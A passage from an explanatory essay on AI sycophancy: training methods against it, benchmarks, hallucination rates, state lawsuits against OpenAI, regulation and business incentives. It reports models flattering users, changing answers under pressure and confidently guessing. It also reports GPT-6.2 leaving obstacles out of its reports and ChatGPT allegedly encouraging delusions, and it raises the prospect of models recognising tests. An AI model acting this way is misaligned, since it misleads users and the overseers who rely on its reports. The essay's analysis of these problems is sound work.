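Under these assumptions, Mytsyk and colleagues proved that a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one when the group is large enough. This does not guarantee that training will make the model honest, because a model that always reported the opposite of what it believed would score just as well. A model that starts out mostly truthful is unlikely to end up doing this. If all 64 responses confidently repeat the user's opinion, they all score zero and the model learns nothing.

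The method worked well on the small model SmolLM3-3B. Before training, the model changed its answer on 23% of the test questions when a user stated an opinion. Afterward it did so on 4%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The results for four other small models were weaker. On the true/false questions, only one clearly improved, and only with one of two sets of instructions. In a separate test with repeated objections, all five models held their position for longer on average, but the gain was statistically clear for only three.

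Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions reduced sycophancy almost as much as the full method. This did not fit the theory, because that reward does not depend on which answer the model gives, and the team could not explain it. Its comparison of scoring rules suggested that the benefit comes from giving larger rewards for rarer answers. This resembles Hörner and Onuchic's proposal that a judge should break ties in favor of the more surprising answer.

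When developers know the right answers, they can instead train the model on examples that pair various user opinions with the correct answer, so that it learns to ignore the opinions. In the same experiments, this reduced the rate of changed answers to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computing.

The truth serum would be most useful for advice, where developers have no list of correct answers. But the experiments covered only questions with two possible answers, and someone who asks whether to leave a job wants more than "true" or "false." The method also makes a model report its own opinion, which may be wrong. If earlier training has biased that opinion in users' favor, the model's honest answers will still flatter them.

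### Personality settings

Companies can also let users decide how blunt an assistant should be, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT's choice of personalities. Someone who selects "candid" has asked for unwelcome facts and is less likely to leave on hearing them, so candor puts less of the company's revenue at risk.

A setting that makes a chatbot more skeptical doesn't help people who keep the default, and those who most need disagreement may be the least likely to ask for it. For example, a man convinced that his neighbors are spying on him will probably not look for such a setting.

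A friendlier setting can leave an assistant's candor intact if it changes only the tone of its answers. Under OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which Georgetown Law quotes, the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. By that standard, a friendly assistant and a candid one could describe a worrying mole in different tones, but both would have to recommend seeing a doctor. The experiments in which warmer training made models less accurate show that changing the tone can also change the facts. A company could check for this by asking the same questions under every personality, and it could publish the error rates.

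A user who turns up an assistant's warmth may not realize that its judgment has changed too, whereas someone who hides their weight on a bathroom scale knows that something is missing. The setting can also harm people who have no say in it, such as the sister of a user who asks a very supportive assistant about their quarrel.

Memory may weaken a candid setting over time. In the MIT study of 38 people's everyday conversations, stored user profiles increased agreement, and even unrelated text from artificial conversations made some models more agreeable. A company that tests its "candid" personality only in new conversations could miss this effect. The researchers suggested letting people reduce personalization in long conversations, which would limit what the model can use to please them.

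Users can also protect themselves by asking neutral questions instead of stating their opinions. Mytsyk and colleagues cite Dubois and others (2026), who found that turning a user's assertion into a neutral question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. "Is this contract fair?" gives a model less to agree with than "I think this contract is fair." An assistant could make that change automatically before it answers.

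### What public rankings reward

Outside tests can push companies toward candor or away from it, depending on how they award points. LM Arena adjusts its rankings for length and formatting, which can sway voters, but answers can still win votes by agreeing with the voter. A company can also tune a model to please voters without making it more useful. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a second-place score on the site, but the score belonged to an experimental version that Meta called "optimized for conversationality." The public version later placed 32nd, according to TechCrunch.

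In SYCON Bench, a test of sycophancy, a user objects over five turns and the score depends on how long the model holds its position. A model that never changed its position would score very well, even if the user had a good argument. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore included questions with known answers in their adapted version, and on these a model that simply never gave in earned a mediocre score. SycEval, another test, separates cases where giving in leads the model to a wrong answer from cases where it leads to a right one.

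Tests of knowledge can discourage a model from admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three, it should be more than 75% sure.

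Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, deducts a point for each wrong answer in its AA-Omniscience test. It also publishes a "hallucination rate," which is how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

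Astra's 59% rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions it doesn't know, not among all its answers. Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest. It gives about 24 wrong answers and admits ignorance 16 times. A second model that knows only 40 answers but guesses wrong on 4% of the rest gives about two wrong answers and admits ignorance 58 times. Someone who can check each answer might prefer the first model, but someone who will act on the answers without checking should probably prefer the second.

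Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis's general index despite its high guessing rate. It scored 62 points, behind Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. A buyer who looked only at that ranking would not learn how often the model guessed.

Buyers might still notice how often a model guesses when they use it. The same article describes developers' complaints that Astra was unstable, communicated poorly and hallucinated more. But it reports that Matt Shumer, an entrepreneur, called the model basically unusable eight minutes after it went online, which is too soon to have measured how often it guesses. Most of the feedback Mowshowitz saw was negative, but his main complaint was that Astra misunderstood what people wanted.

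None of this shows that buyers punish overconfidence. The models also differ in price, speed and ability, and the companies have not published how many customers left because of false answers. A company could test this by giving similar customers the same model with different instructions about when to admit ignorance. If customers stayed with the version that guessed less, companies would have a commercial reason to make their models admit ignorance, even without a regulator.

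### What the law reaches

American officials have addressed flattery by AI assistants more directly than American laws have. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs." They asked the companies to allow independent audits, let the auditors publish without company approval, and notify users exposed to harmful answers. They warned that the companies might be breaking existing state laws, but the letter created no new duties.

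On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but coordinated their cases and use the same lawyers. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims.

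The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

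These are allegations, and even if the states win, the effect on flattery may be limited because the central complaint is about what OpenAI told the public. A company found to have made false safety promises could change the promises without changing the assistant. A settlement could go further if it required sycophancy tests or outside audits.

OpenAI's answers to earlier accusations suggest how it might defend itself. In 2025 it told the New York Times that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior." OpenAI thereby accepted that the product can reinforce harmful behavior but denied any intent. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to validate users and foster dependence. OpenAI replied in court in November 2025 that Raine had broken its terms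 of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI was disputing that ChatGPT caused his death, and a court could accept that defense without deciding whether ChatGPT was too agreeable.

State laws on companion chatbots mostly address dangers other than flattery. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar requirements, with extra protection for minors. Neither law prohibits a chatbot from flattering adults. An earlier version of SB 243 would also have restricted rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed the restriction.

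HB 2225, a Washington State bill introduced in January 2026, listed excessive praise meant to build emotional attachment or prolong use among the manipulative techniques that companies must not use on minors. That describes flattery, but a regulator would have to show that the praise was meant to have those effects, and the provision would not protect adults.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that overpraises a poem would not meet that test. One that repeatedly encouraged someone to stop taking necessary medicine might, but a regulator would have to show the technique was purposeful.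 If the behavior emerged from training on users' ratings, the company could argue it was unintentional.

Chinese regulators have focused on emotional dependence. In December 2025, China's internet regulator drafted rules for humanlike AI services that would ban emotional manipulation and designing services to addict users. The rules would also require a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They could cover flattery that keeps people hooked, but not an isolated, falsely reassuring answer from an assistant that someone uses once a month.

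### Why display rules transfer poorly

There is no agreed way to measure the accuracy of a conversation about a marriage, as there is for a battery's remaining energy. Two sensible counselors could disagree about who is at fault, so a regulator could not measure how much the assistant had overstated the user's case. The regulator also hears only one side of the story, and usually has no right to read the conversation.

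A general warning that the assistant may be too agreeable would not help much either. If it appeared on every answer, users could not tell which ones to doubt.

Regulators could measure consistency instead of truth. A tester could describe the same quarrel twice, once as each person involved, without changing the facts. If the assistant tells both people they were entirely right, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester does not need to know which. Companies could publish the number of such contradictions per 100 quarrels, and others could check it.

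That figure would have weaknesses. An assistant could avoid contradictions by always replying that both people have a point, which withholds a judgment the user may need. Similarly, one of the models that Mytsyk and colleagues trained gave the same answer to every question, so users' opinions never changed its answer, but it was right only about half the time. Companies could also train their models on the published test. Testers would need to keep writing new quarrels that resemble ordinary conversations, especially if models are getting better at recognizing tests.

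### Who pays for the assistant

How a company earns money affects which kinds of flattery are profitable. Suppose a candid answer ends a conversation after five messages, while a flattering one keeps it going for eight. A company that sells advertising gets three more chances to show an ad. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra and pays for the additional computing, but it still has a reason to flatter if pleased customers are less likely to cancel.

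OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. It promised that ads would not influence answers and said it did not optimize for time spent in the product. The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude would remain free of ads, partly because advertising would reward longer conversations. Both announcements are statements of policy, and Anthropic was also promoting its product against a rival's, so they are not evidence of which assistant flatters people less.

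Subscriptions did not remove the pressure on OpenAI to increase use. The company set its internal goal of more daily users before it announced the advertising test. Most people used ChatGPT without paying, and a free user who comes back every day may eventually subscribe. Paying customers also have influence, as OpenAI showed when it brought back GPT-4o.

Business customers often pay for the amount of text a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one, so padding an answer with compliments earns the seller slightly more. But businesses can compare the cost of finished work. 极客公园 reported that Artificial Analysis's tasks cost an average of $4 each with Astra and $26.54 with Claude Fable 5.2. A company can run the same comparison on its own invoices or code.

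A business that can check the results has a strong reason to reject false reassurance, because mistakes cost it money. Such customers can trace faults like the obstacles GPT-6.2 omitted from its reports. A programmer who discovers that a file is missing, for example, knows that the assistant failed to mention it. OpenAI measured the problem and added a remedy to Codex, but it has not said whether customers' complaints influenced the decision.

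Checking protects a business less when the person using the assistant doesn't bear the consequences of its mistakes. Employees may rate an assistant highly because it praises their drafts, and their employer may renew the contract because of those ratings. A clothing shop may want its assistant to tell customers that everything suits them, because the shop profits from the flattery, at least until customers start returning the clothes.
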